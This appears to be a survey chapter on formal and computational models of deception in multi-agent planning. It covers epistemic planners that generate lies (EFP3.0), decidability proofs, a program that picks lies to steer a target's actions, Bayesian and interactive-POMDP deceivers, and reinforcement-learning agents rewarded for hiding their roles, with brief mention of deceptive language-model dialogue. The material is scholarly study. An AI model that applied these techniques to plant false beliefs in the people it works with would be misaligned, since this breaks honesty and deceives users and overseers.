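Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023), in *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, built these models into a planner called EFP3.0. Their leading example changes the story of the locked box. The coin lies tails up, and everyone knows that nobody has seen it. Only A has the key. A is looking at the box, while B and C are not, and only agents who are looking can take in an announcement. A wants to learn which side is up and wants B and C to believe the opposite:

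B_a ¬h ∧ B_b h ∧ B_c h

The plan has five steps.

| Step | A on the coin | B and C on the coin | B and C on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no view | no view | A has no view |
| 1. A signals B to look | no view | no view | A has no view |
| 2. A signals C to look | no view | no view | A has no view |
| 3. A opens the box | no view | no view | A has no view |
| 4. A peeks | tails | no view | A knows which side is up |
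| 5. A announces "heads" | tails | heads (false) | A believes heads (false) |

The first three steps change nobody's belief about the coin. The signals make B and C able to hear the announcement, and the open box lets A peek. When she does, B and C, as partial observers, learn only that she now knows which side is up. The lie then sends their arrows to the world where the coin shows heads. Leaving out duplicate worlds, and keeping only the beliefs about the coin, the result is:

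```
   loop: A                              loop: A, B, C
   (T, lie)  ------- B, C ------->  (H, accepted)
   tails (actual)                       heads
```

A also believes that B and C believe the coin shows heads, so she can tell that her plan has worked.

A could not have said "heads" before peeking, because that would have been a bluff, and B and C would have rejected it, knowing she had not looked. It makes sense for them to watch her peek, since this gives them a reason to think she is well informed, but the model for lies does not require such a reason. By the definitions as printed, A could open the box and peek before signaling B and C. They would still think she had no view on the coin, just like the latecomer, and would still believe her lie.

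The model for lies also has difficulty with beliefs about who is listening. In Son's version of the domain, only the agent who signals and the agent who receives the signal notice it. If A signals C, B does not notice and still thinks that C is not looking, so B should conclude that C missed the announcement. But the model works out who is listening in the actual world alone and applies the answer to every possible world, so B ends up believing that C heard it too. Son remarks that the results on untruthful announcements may need another look for this reason.

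The plan also raises the guard's problem in a new form. A knows from the start that she can carry out every step, but she cannot know that "heads" will be a lie. If the coin showed heads, the same five steps would have her tell B and C the truth. The planner can put "heads" in the plan only because its description of the problem includes the coin's position, which A doesn't learn until step 4. To plan from her own point of view, A would need a plan with a branch, in which she peeks and then announces whichever side is not showing. EFP3.0 produces only sequences without branches, and a fixed announcement would be a lie in only one of the two cases.

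### How EFP3.0 searches

EFP3.0 finds such sequences by trying actions forward from the start:

1. Compute the initial epistemic states that fit the description, and put them in a queue with an empty plan.
2. Take the first entry from the queue. If the goal holds in all its states, return its plan.
3. Otherwise, apply each action that is executable in all those states, and add each result to the queue with the action appended to the plan.
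4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, report failure.

The breadth-first version examines all shorter plans before any longer ones, so the first solution it finds is as short as possible. The other version first examines the states that satisfy the most subgoals.

The description of the initial state must be restricted. Fabiano explains in *Planning while Believing to Know* that, for the earlier EFP planners, infinitely many epistemic states can fit an unrestricted description. EFP3.0 uses the same method as the first of those planners, which requires a particular kind of S5 theory. Agents in S5 may not know everything, but they have no false beliefs. The plan itself therefore has to create any false belief in the goal, and cannot build on a mistake that C already holds at the start.

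EFP3.0 solves what Löwe and colleagues call the absolute problem. A performs all five actions in the coin plan, but the search may use anybody's actions, including those of the intended victims. A plan in which B signals C would count as a solution. The planner also assumes that nobody interferes, for example that B does not walk over and peek.

### Run times

Pham and colleagues tested EFP3.0 on four standard domains, modified so that achieving the goals required lying. In Grapevine, agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is in the same room. In Selective Communication, agents along a corridor can also hear what others say in neighbouring rooms. In Collaboration and Communication, agents look for boxes and tell each other where the boxes are. The tests ran on a quad-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows some of the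 times in seconds. "Steps" is the length of the shortest plan.

| Domain | Agents | Actions | Steps | Breadth-first | With heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the Box | 3 | 24 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| | | | 5 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| | | | 6 | 35.73 | 1.34 |
| Grapevine | 3 | 42 | 2 | 4.15 | 1.28 |
| | | | 3 | 77.11 | 1.76 |
| | | | 4 | 2,012.80 | 3.41 |
| Selective Communication | 9 | 25 | 10 | 902.84 | 3.54 (a 13-step plan) |
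| Collaboration and Communication | 2 | 24 | 7 | 1,349.77 | no plan |

In the coin domain, each additional step in the plan multiplied the breadth-first search time by about eight. In Grapevine, the third step multiplied it by 19 and the fourth by 26. With a fourth agent in Grapevine, finding a two-step plan took almost three minutes, and the planner found no three-step plan within the hour. Part of the search time comes from agents having more things they can say when they can lie. With three agents, Grapevine has 42 actions, compared with 24 in the truthful version, where finding a four-step plan took 136 seconds, though for a different goal.

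The heuristic, which counts how many parts of the goal already hold, could shorten the search enormously, but it failed on 9 of the 31 problems that required lies. In the five-step coin plan, the count stays at zero through the first three steps, then rises to one when A peeks and to three when she lies. Deception often needs preparatory steps like the first three, which do not raise the count.

Pham and colleagues attribute the failures to the heuristic being inadmissible, which means it can overestimate the distance to the goal. That explains why some plans were longer than necessary, but it doesn't fully explain why the search sometimes found no plan at all. The search probably also kept exploring states that met most of the goal but didn't lead to a solution. The algorithm as printed does not check whether it has already reached an equivalent state, so it can keep cycling through the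 same states.

The two earlier planners in the comparison, EFP1.0 and EFP2.0, solved none of the problems that required lies. Pham and colleagues note that this was expected, because those planners' languages had no untruthful announcements. The failures reflect what the planners can express, not how fast they are. On truthful problems, which all the planners could handle, EFP2.0 in its fastest configuration was much faster than EFP3.0 with breadth-first search. It found a five-step Grapevine plan in 24 seconds, while EFP3.0 took 1,288 seconds. With the heuristic, EFP3.0 took less than one second.

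### An earlier planner with lies

In 2021, Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues published a method for planning with lies in *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies*, whose abstract reports an implementation in the solver EFP. But Pham and colleagues later said that, to the best of their knowledge, EFP3.0 is the first epistemic planner that can produce plans with untruthful announcements and handle goals about false beliefs. The EFP3.0 paper does not cite the 2021 paper, although two of the earlier paper's five authors, Pontelli and Son, also co-wrote the later one.

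In Fabiano and colleagues' 2021 method, the modeller assigns each agent who hears an announcement one of three attitudes towards the speaker. Trustful listeners believe what she says, mistrustful listeners believe the opposite, and stubborn listeners keep the view they had. The attitude can depend on a condition, so the same listener may trust a speaker in one state and distrust her in another.

In a worked example from the supplement to *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies*, an agent knows that a coin shows tails but announces heads. The trustful listener wrongly believes heads. The mistrustful listener correctly believes tails and thinks the speaker does too. In another example, the speaker honestly announces tails, and the mistrustful listener wrongly believes heads. A planner can therefore deceive a mistrustful listener by having someone tell him the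 truth. To give a trustful and a mistrustful listener the same false belief, the planner has to arrange for them to hear different things, because a single public announcement would leave them with opposite beliefs.

The claim to be first is therefore too broad. Fabiano writes that EFP could handle problems with lying agents once it included these attitudes, and that one other planner could too. His thesis also describes Grapevine goals in which agents have misconceptions about each other's beliefs, so goals about false beliefs were not new in 2023 either. The comparison with EFP2.0 does not settle which planner was first, because Pham and colleagues ran EFP2.0 with its 2020 update rules, which did not include attitudes.

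The worked examples from 2021 each carry out a single action. With EFP3.0, Pham and colleagues went further and reported how long it takes to find whole plans that contain lies. The planner also determines from the listeners' beliefs whether a lie will succeed, so a modeller doesn't have to specify in advance who will believe it. In 2024, Son still described the implementation as preliminary.

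## The cost of planning over nested beliefs

EFP3.0, like every other planner, slows down as plans get longer. Epistemic planners also aren't guaranteed to finish. A classical planner with n facts has at most 2^n states to search, so it eventually either reaches the goal or shows that no plan exists. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* points out that several worlds in one epistemic state can agree on all the facts, so the states can keep growing as the plan gets longer.

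The number of worlds grows because the product update pairs worlds with events, so an action with two events can double it. Some of the resulting worlds are redundant. If two worlds agree on the facts and their arrows lead to matching worlds, a planner can merge them without changing what anybody believes, but merging does not always stop the growth.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two generals, a and b, camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They can win only by attacking together, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on any trip. General a decides to attack at dawn and sends the messenger to tell b, who sends him back to confirm, and so on. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2019) works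 through three deliveries.

| Messages delivered | Worlds | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | b does not know about the attack |
| 1 | 3 | a does not know that b knows |
| 2 | 4 | b does not know that a knows that b knows |
| 3 | 5 | a does not know that b knows that a knows that b knows |

Suppose the goal is common knowledge of the attack, meaning that both agents know, both know that both know, and so on. No number of messages is enough, because in every state a chain of arrows leads from the actual world to one where agent a never decided to attack. A planner that tries longer and longer plans will run forever without showing that no plan exists, because each delivery produces a new state to explore.

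### Planning problems that simulate a computer

In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), Aucher and Bolander proved that the plan existence problem, which asks whether a given epistemic planning problem has a solution, is undecidable. This means that no program can answer yes or no correctly in every case, so no planner can always detect when a problem has no solution.

Bolander and Andersen had already proved this in 2011 for three agents, using actions that change facts. Aucher and Bolander allowed only actions that change beliefs.

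| Agents | Logic | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | any logic from K, with no conditions on the arrows, to S5 | undecidable |
| One, without negative introspection | K, KT, K4 or S4 | undecidable |
| One, with negative introspection | K45 or S5 | decidable |

The first row also covers agents who can be deceived, because every S5 model is also a KD45 model. A single agent with negative introspection is easier to handle because its beliefs about its own beliefs reduce to beliefs about facts, so only finitely many states remain once equivalent states are merged.

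The proof turns a simple computer, called a two-counter machine, into a planning problem. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, jump to another instruction, or halt. It can also subtract one from a counter, or jump if that counter is already at zero. No program can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. For one agent in K, the translation works as follows:

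1. Three chains of worlds start from the actual world. Their lengths represent the number of the current instruction and the values of the two counters.
2. Each instruction becomes an action. To add one to a counter, the event model makes two copies of the next-to-last world in its chain, so the chain becomes one world longer.
3. The actions' preconditions use nested belief operators to measure the chains. The action for instruction 7 can happen only when the first chain represents 7.
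4. The goal is for the first chain to represent the halting instruction.

At each step, only the action for the machine's next move is possible. A plan therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, and a program that could always decide whether a plan exists would also solve the halting problem.

In S5, a single agent's arrows would connect every world in a chain to every other, so the chain's length would be lost. Aucher and Bolander therefore use two agents and replace each world in the chain with a group of three, linked by the two agents' arrows in turn. The value of a counter then depends on how many times "agent 1 considers it possible that agent 0 considers it possible that..." can repeat, so the machine needs unlimited nesting to store arbitrarily large numbers.

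### Actions that keep planning decidable

One way to avoid undecidability is to restrict what the preconditions can mention. The results below are for several agents.

| Preconditions | Can actions change facts? | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | no | decidable |
| Facts only | yes | decidable |
| One level of belief | no | undecidable |
| One level of belief | yes | undecidable |
| Two levels of belief | no | undecidable |

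The case in the third row remained open until Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled it with a puzzle about blocks. Each block has one string of zeros and ones on top and another on the bottom. The puzzle is to decide whether some row of blocks, with repeats allowed, has the same string along the top as along the bottom. No program can do this for every set of blocks. In the planning version, the plan first lays out the blocks and then removes matching symbols from the ends of the two strings. It succeeds if nothing is left over.

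Even the decidable cases can take a lot of computation. Bolander reports that the first row is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow exponentially. For the second row, he cites an upper bound on time that grows by another exponential with each level of belief in the goal.

Anne's trick falls in the decidable class, because moving the marble changes a fact, and who notices depends only on who can see whom, which is also a fact. A lie has the precondition B_a ¬φ, so it belongs to the class of actions with at least one level of belief. But Achilleos's undecidability proof uses actions much stranger than lies, so it does not show that planning with lies alone is undecidable.

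Lies that everybody hears do not increase the number of worlds. In van Ditmarsch's model, a speaker with consistent beliefs is either honest, lying or bluffing in each world, so each world pairs with exactly one event. A planner limited to such announcements would have finitely many states to search. Secrecy can make the models grow, because representing an agent who misses the announcement requires the event "nothing happened", which copies every world.

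Burigana and colleagues restrict the logic instead of the actions. They add a commutativity axiom to S5: if i knows that j knows something, then j knows that i knows it. They prove that this limits the size of the states, which makes planning decidable. The axiom suits teams whose members act in full view of one another, but it rules out the one-sided knowledge that an eavesdropper depends on. It also rules out the generals' situation after a single message, when b knows that a knows about the attack but a does not know that b knows.

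This logic is a form of S5, so it also rules out false beliefs. A planner using it could leave Sally unsure where the marble is but could not give her a false belief about its location.

### Turning beliefs into a list of facts

In *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015), Muise, Belle and colleagues represent a state as a list of statements, such as "B believes the coin shows heads" and "B believes that C believes it shows heads", instead of as worlds and arrows. They treat each statement as an ordinary fact that is either on the list or not, so a classical planner can do the search.

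To keep the list finite, the modeller limits depth, the number of belief operators stacked in one statement. The list also excludes beliefs of the form "p or q". With three agents and one fact, there are 62 statements up to depth two and 254 up to depth three, counting both "believes" and "considers possible". Each further level adds four times as many statements as the one before.

A classical planner would not treat B_b h and B_b ¬h as contradictory, so the translation adds effects that keep beliefs consistent. If agent 1 tells agent 2 a secret, s, the modeller writes only the effect B_2 s. The translation adds effects that make ¬B_2 ¬s true and remove B_2 ¬s and ¬B_2 s. An agent who believed ¬s therefore comes to believe s, instead of believing everything as she would under the product update.

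This is enough for many deceptions. The modeller can write a lie as an action that adds B_b h even when the coin shows tails. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2022) also includes "misconception", where an agent has a false belief about someone else's belief, among the possible goals in its Grapevine domain.

That goal needs a depth of at least two. Suppose B and C have both seen that the coin shows tails, and A wants B to think that C has been fooled: B_c ¬h ∧ B_b B_c h. With a limit of one, the list contains the same statements about what each agent believes whether A succeeds or fails:

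| Statement | Depth | B is right about C | B is wrong about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin shows tails | 0 | yes | yes |
| B believes tails | 1 | yes | yes |
| C believes tails | 1 | yes | yes |
| B believes that C believes heads | 2 | no | yes |

Without the last row, the two situations are the same state, so the planner cannot express A's goal or detect an action that achieves it. Muise and colleagues do not count the planning agent's own beliefs towards the limit, so with a limit of one, A can still take into account what she thinks B believes about the coin when she plans.

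Excluding "or" has a drawback too. When B watches A peek at the coin, B learns that A believes heads or A believes tails, without learning which. The list cannot express this, although it is B's reason for trusting what A says next. A modeller could add a separate fact such as "A is well informed", but would then have to keep it consistent with everything else by hand. *E-PDDL* (2021), an earlier proposal for a common planning language, makes the related objection that Muise and colleagues' input language requires the modeller to specify all the effects of each action explicitly. So although the translation fills in logical consequences, the modeller still has to do much of the work of determining who an action will fool.

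Like EFP3.0, the method also assumes that the planner controls what everyone does, including the intended victim.

### Believing the last thing seen

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky's justified perspectives model (2023) derives agents' beliefs from what they have seen. An agent who can no longer see the marble believes it is where the agent last saw it. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), which extends the model to group beliefs, describes how the planner keeps the whole sequence of states that a plan has passed through. From this it constructs the sequence that Sally believes took place, using the last value she saw for anything she could not see.

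The planner works out what Sally thinks Anne believes by applying the same procedure to Sally's sequence. It can therefore represent Sally being wrong about Anne without listing every possible nested belief in advance. The method suits deceptions that leave someone with outdated information. Lies are harder to represent this way, because a listener who hears that the marble is in the drawer has not seen it there.

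Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, use the same principle but represent both knowledge and belief. For each agent and fact, they record whether the agent has a true belief about the fact, and whether the agent has a "mere" belief, one that is not knowledge. Here is Sally's belief about the marble, with a last step in which she checks:

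| Step | True belief? | Mere belief? | Sally's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally sees the marble in the basket | yes | no | observes |
| Sally leaves | yes | yes | lucky belief |
| Anne moves the marble | no | yes | false belief |
| Sally looks in the box | yes | no | observes |

The remaining combination, neither true nor mere belief, means Sally has no belief on the matter. Looking resets the two entries, so the model avoids the problem Son found with the product update. If Anne put the marble back before Sally looked, Sally's false belief would become true by luck, without her changing her mind.

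The method allows two levels of belief, enough for the story in which John secretly watches Mary move the chocolate. Engesser and colleagues give an example goal in which one agent has a false belief while another keeps a correct one. They prove that planning in this framework is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. They note that most earlier fragments with this complexity rule out actions that make agents less certain, and so cannot model most false-belief tasks.

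Its actions can change facts or make agents start or stop observing, but agents can't say anything to each other, so the model can't represent lies. It also has trouble with a situation deceivers often face. If Anne can see that Sally is not watching the marble, the model requires Anne to know whether Sally has a true belief, a false belief or no belief about where it is. In real life, Anne might see that Sally has her back turned and not know where Sally thinks the marble is.

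### Planning for the likeliest outcome

A deceiver also has to deal with her own uncertainty. *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) describes a planner that uses plausibility rankings to find plans that succeed if every action has the outcome the agent considers most plausible. In the paper's example, someone at the top of a dark staircase does not know whether the light bulb works. No plan is guaranteed to get her down safely, because the bulb may be broken, and although she might make it down in the dark, she would probably trip. The sensible plan is to switch on the light, expecting it to work, and then go down.

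The framework has only one agent, so the planner can be wrong about the bulb but has nobody to deceive. Adding other agents would bring back undecidability unless the modeller also added restrictions. If every agent assigns equal plausibility to all the worlds it cannot rule out, belief is the same as S5 knowledge, and Aucher and Bolander's undecidability result applies.

The methods differ in which deceptions they can express:

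| Method | B wrong about a fact | B wrong about C's belief | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only (S5) | no | no | no |
| Muise and colleagues, depth one | yes | no | yes, with effects written by the modeller |
| Muise and colleagues, depth two or more | yes | yes | yes, with effects written by the modeller |
| Justified perspectives | yes | yes | not directly |
| Engesser and colleagues | yes | yes, but no deeper | no |
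| Andersen and colleagues | no, only the planner can be wrong | no | no |

### Learning where to search

Other researchers keep the full epistemic states and try to search fewer of them. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* trains a graph neural network to estimate how many steps separate a state from the goal. Such a network takes graphs as input, and epistemic states are already graphs of worlds and arrows. The training examples come from smaller searches, in which the planner explores part of the space and records each state's distance to the nearest goal it finds. This estimate could help with the preparatory steps of a deception, for which EFP3.0's heuristic gives no guidance.

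The search chooses the state with the lowest sum of the estimate and the steps already taken. When it ignored the steps taken, it solved 49 of 79 problems instead of 75. The next table compares the learned heuristic with breadth-first search on problems not used for training. The numbers of states and the times are averages over the middle half of the results for problems that both methods solved.

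| Test problems | Solved: learned / breadth-first | States expanded | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration and Communication | 18 / 18 of 18 | 65 / 610 | 996 / 1,610 |
| Grapevine | 8 / 10 of 12 | 157 / 448 | 6,512 / 5,094 |
| All six domains | 59 / 61 of 66 | 64 / 242 | 1,001 / 922 |
| All domains, with one network trained on the first two | 55 / 55 of 59 | 288 / 389 | 4,116 / 1,384 |

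The network cut the number of states by almost three quarters across the six domains, but this saved no time overall because each state took longer to evaluate. It also solved two fewer problems. The paper attributes much of the delay to the planner sending states to the network one at a time instead of in batches. In a separate comparison with four existing heuristics, the network trained on two domains solved 64 of 75 problems, while the existing heuristics solved 37 to 62.

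### A common language and a competition

Burigana and Fabiano's common language lets a modeller define a library of action types, such as public announcements or private sensing, and write problems that use only those types. The library therefore determines exactly which part of the logic a planner must handle.

The first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held at a conference in Dublin in the summer of 2026, used this language. It ranked planners first by correctness, then by the range of problems they could handle, then by time and memory use. Planners that do not use dynamic epistemic logic could enter if they translated the problems into their own format. DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud, took second place, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* (2026), an announcement from LISV, the French laboratory where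 he works.

Competitors had to submit each plan as a list of actions without branches. A plan for A to peek at the coin and then announce the side not showing would fit this format only if the modeller had defined "announce the opposite" as a single action.

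## Deceiving someone into acting, and the question of intent

EFP3.0's plan for the coin ends as soon as B and C believe that the wrong side is up, regardless of what they do afterwards. Most deceivers, however, care mainly about what the deceived person does. An intruder who wants a guard to watch the wrong door cares about the guard's beliefs only because they affect where the guard stands. The intruder's goal is an ordinary fact, the guard's position, and giving the guard a false belief is one way to bring it about.

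### Getting someone to make the plan you want

In his master's thesis at North Carolina State University, *Strategic Deception in Agents* (2004), Christian built the deception planner, a program that plans how to deceive someone into acting. In his opening example, Danielle's car has broken down and she is walking to a gas station to phone for help. A serial killer tells her that the phone there is out of order and offers her the one in his house. Danielle still wants to phone for help, so she makes a new plan that takes her into the house.

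The program's only output is a list of statements about the world, some true and some false. To choose them, it needs a detailed model of the target: her goals, the actions she can take, the facts she is certain of, the beliefs she would give up if someone contradicted them, and what she notices in each place. The program assumes she always adopts one of the shortest plans she can find.

Christian's worked example takes place in a small building. The target is in the start room and wants to carry the key to the goal room. She believes she knows the layout but doesn't know that the key is in room A. The deceiver wants her to enter the side room, a dead end, carrying the key.

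```
   start ---- A ---- B ---- goal
              |
             side
```

The program proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a plan that achieves the target's goal and passes through the deceiver's goal on the way. It may use false facts if a lie could supply them. Here it finds: go to A, take the key, go to the side room, go to the goal room. The last step needs a door that doesn't exist.
2. It checks when she would discover the lie. She notices the doors of any room she is in, so she will find out in the side room, which is late enough for the deceiver.
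3. It simulates her replanning with an ordinary planner, using what she would then believe. This produces a rival plan through room B, also four steps long, which she might prefer.
4. It looks for a lie that would block the rival plan. Denying the door between A and B would fail, because she will see that door when she fetches the key. Denying the door between B and the goal room is safe.
5. It repeats the simulation until no rival turns up in the time allowed. If it can't block a rival, it revises the original plan.

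The deceiver tells her one truth, that the key is in room A, and two lies, that the side room leads to the goal room and that room B does not.

Christian built the search on an existing planner, LPG, and changed how it rates unfinished plans. The more actions a plan still needs to reach the deceiver's goal, or to keep a lie hidden until then, the worse its rating. The program treats the deceiver's goal as infinitely far away if nothing the target might do for her own purposes would lead to it. For example, if she had no use for the key, no set of statements would get her to pick it up.

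The target is otherwise easy to deceive, because she accepts every statement that doesn't contradict what she is certain of and never wonders what the speaker wants. The program can still fail, because it assumes that she plans perfectly while its own search may miss a shorter rival plan. Christian reports success in "a significant number of cases" but gives no count, and he did not test the program on people.

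### A tip about two doors

Christian's target either believes something or doesn't, but a guard choosing where to stand has to weigh probabilities. Suppose a building has a left door and a right door, and he can watch only one. He starts at 50-50 and thinks that a tip names the correct door with probability 0.8. The intruder, who will use the left door, sends an anonymous tip: "the right door". By Bayes' rule, the guard's new belief is:

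P(right | tip) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

He now expects to catch the intruder with probability 0.8 at the right door and 0.2 at the left, so he watches the right door and the intruder enters through the left.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives the general form of this calculation:

b′(s) ∝ π(m | s) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the listener's old belief in state s, b′(s) is the new one, and π(m | s) is how likely the listener thinks the speaker would be to say m if s were the case. The listener then takes the action with the highest expected reward. A deceptive speaker benefits from the difference between π and what they really do.

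A guard who expects deception uses the same formula with a different π.

| The guard's view of the tip | Chance that it names the correct door | His belief in "right" afterwards | Door he watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.8 | 0.8 | right |
| From a friend or an enemy, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| From an enemy | 0.2 | 0.2 | left |

In the last row, the lie sends the guard to the correct door. An intruder who foresaw this would have sent a true tip, "the left door", and the guard would have gone to the right-hand door. If each keeps trying to outguess the other, the guard can always choose by tossing a coin, which catches the intruder half the time whatever the tip.

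The guard's initial belief also matters. If he had given the right door only a 15% chance, the same tip from a source he trusts would have raised it to 41%. His belief would be much less accurate than before, but he would still watch the left door.

### A deceiver who is unsure of the listener

The intruder in this example knows how much the guard trusts tips. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the deceiver, Donald, only estimates. Suppose Donald is selling a car that he knows is unsafe. Ivan asks whether it is safe, and Donald thinks that Ivan will buy it if he believes so. Donald estimates his chance of deceiving Ivan by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at communicating, and his confidence in his model of Ivan's mind. In their worked case:

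0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

A reckless Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75. If his trust is below his threshold, Ivan believes the opposite of what he hears.

With these numbers, a cautious Donald decides not to risk a lie and admits that the car is unsafe, but a sceptical Ivan concludes that it is safe and buys it. A reckless Donald says that it is safe, and Ivan walks away. Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception" and warn that scepticism can lead people to the false beliefs a deceiver would want them to hold.

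Donald does not anticipate this because, when he simulates Ivan's reasoning, he assumes that Ivan will believe the answer. Ivan's distrust lowers Donald's estimate of success but never changes the simulated conclusion. If Donald simulated Ivan believing the opposite of the answer, he would tell the truth on purpose, but Sarkadi and colleagues leave that case to a model with deeper nesting. Ivan's rule is also odd, because if his trust is the probability that an answer is true, then at 0.7 a guard with no prior view would act on the answer, while a sceptical Ivan believes the opposite.

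### Planning against someone who is also planning

Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, are a standard way to model such nested reasoning. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), one agent is unsure of the state of the world, updates its probabilities as it observes things, and chooses actions for their long-term expected reward. The interactive version adds the other agent's mind to the state:

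IS_{i,l} = S × M_{j,l−1}

At level l, agent i has a probability distribution over pairs of a world state from S and a model of agent j. The model includes j's preferences and j's beliefs about i, which are at level l − 1. The nesting has to stop, so an agent at the lowest level treats all other agents as part of the environment.

Work on interactive POMDPs usually assumes that no action directly changes another agent's model, and *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) states this assumption explicitly. A deceiver can therefore influence another agent's beliefs only through what that agent observes. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) applies the framework to a defender who deceives a hacker to learn the hacker's intent.

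In such models, the goal need not include a false belief. If misleading j increases the expected reward, the best policy will mislead j. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) show in *ℵ-IPOMDP* how this happens in a bargaining game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

The receiver expects one of two kinds of sender. A self-interested sender opens low and raises the offer after a refusal, while a random sender ignores refusals. The receiver therefore does best to refuse the first kind initially and accept everything from the second. The real sender is self-interested but can simulate the receiver's reasoning. She opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender of the expected kind would hardly ever make, and the receiver concludes that her offers are random. She then cuts them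 sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so low offers don't count against the receiver's conclusion. On average the sender keeps 40 to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on her preferences.

Alon and colleagues define a deceptive policy by three conditions. The policy must be worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other. For some part of the game, the victim must find a wrong description of the deceiver at least as probable as the right one. The victim must also do worse because of it. Alon and colleagues estimate this loss by comparing the reward received with the reward expected.

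The receiver makes this mistake partly because the set-up doesn't let it consider a sender who plans around its beliefs. Alon and colleagues accept that the receiver can't reason at the sender's level, and instead give it an alarm that checks whether the offers and rewards look like what it expected. If they don't, the receiver stops trusting its model and plays defensively, for example by refusing offers even when this lowers its own reward. This penalizes the sender for the trick and led to more equal outcomes, although a sender that reasons at a still deeper level could plan around the alarm.

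### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

Solving an interactive POMDP exactly is infeasible for most games, so Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, used reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. In the main version of their game, Rescue the General, four blue players must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes two of them working together. One red player must find the general and shoot him, and one green player harvests trees. Blue players can't see who is on which team. Players can't talk, so they can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot.

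The researchers gave the red player a bonus for hiding its role, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. After each action, the red player estimates how an observer would revise the belief that it is red:

ρ = (probability that a red player would act this way) / (probability that a player of unknown role would)

The bonus is −log ρ. If a red player would take some action with probability 0.1 and a player of unknown role would take it with probability 0.4, then ρ is 1/4 and the bonus is about 1.4. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the player was red would lower that to 5% after seeing the action.

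Both probabilities depend on what the red player thinks the observer believes red has seen. Shooting towards the general gives red away only if the observer realises that red can see the general. If the observer is already certain that the player is red, ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero, so red gains nothing by pretending.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without.

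| | With the bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that blue players gave to others' true roles | 0.617 ± 0.08 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Red's average score (10 for a win, −10 for a loss) | −7.21 ± 0.58 | −8.71 ± 0.04 |

A blue player who ignored the game and relied only on the number of players on each team would score 0.659 on the first measure. The researchers conclude that the deceptive red player left blue worse informed than if blue had observed nothing. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the range around blue's score of 0.617 includes 0.659.

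Red still lost most of its games, and its score improved only late in training. The bonus rewarded false beliefs directly, but blue could be wrong about who was red and still rescue the general. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The green player learned to deceive without being rewarded for it, perhaps because blue became hostile to green players once red started to imitate them.

The training method also let the red player learn to guess what others thought of it by comparing its guesses with their actual predictions, which a real deceiver would not have. A later paper, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), puts language models in a similar game, Among Us, and treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

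### Goal, means or side effect

Red's bonus makes its motive plain, but motives don't always show in the result. Suppose Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box while Sally is out of the room. Sally's false belief is Anne's goal if she just enjoys fooling Sally, a means if she wants time to herself while Sally searches the basket, and a side effect if she is tidying up. The event model and the final state, box ∧ B_S basket, are the same in all three cases.

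Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as deception. Sarkadi and colleagues require the deceiver to have an ulterior goal, and the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) accordingly describes the false belief as a subgoal. This requirement fits the Anne who wants time to herself better than the one who enjoys the trick for its own sake. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a survey, says that a definition by Sakama and Caminada also allows for unintentional deception, which might include the tidy Anne.

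Telling these cases apart requires a test of intent. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that people intend an outcome of their action if they would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that the formal version counts people as intending outcomes they don't believe they can influence. They ask instead whether some other action would have been just as good if it were certain to produce the same outcome.

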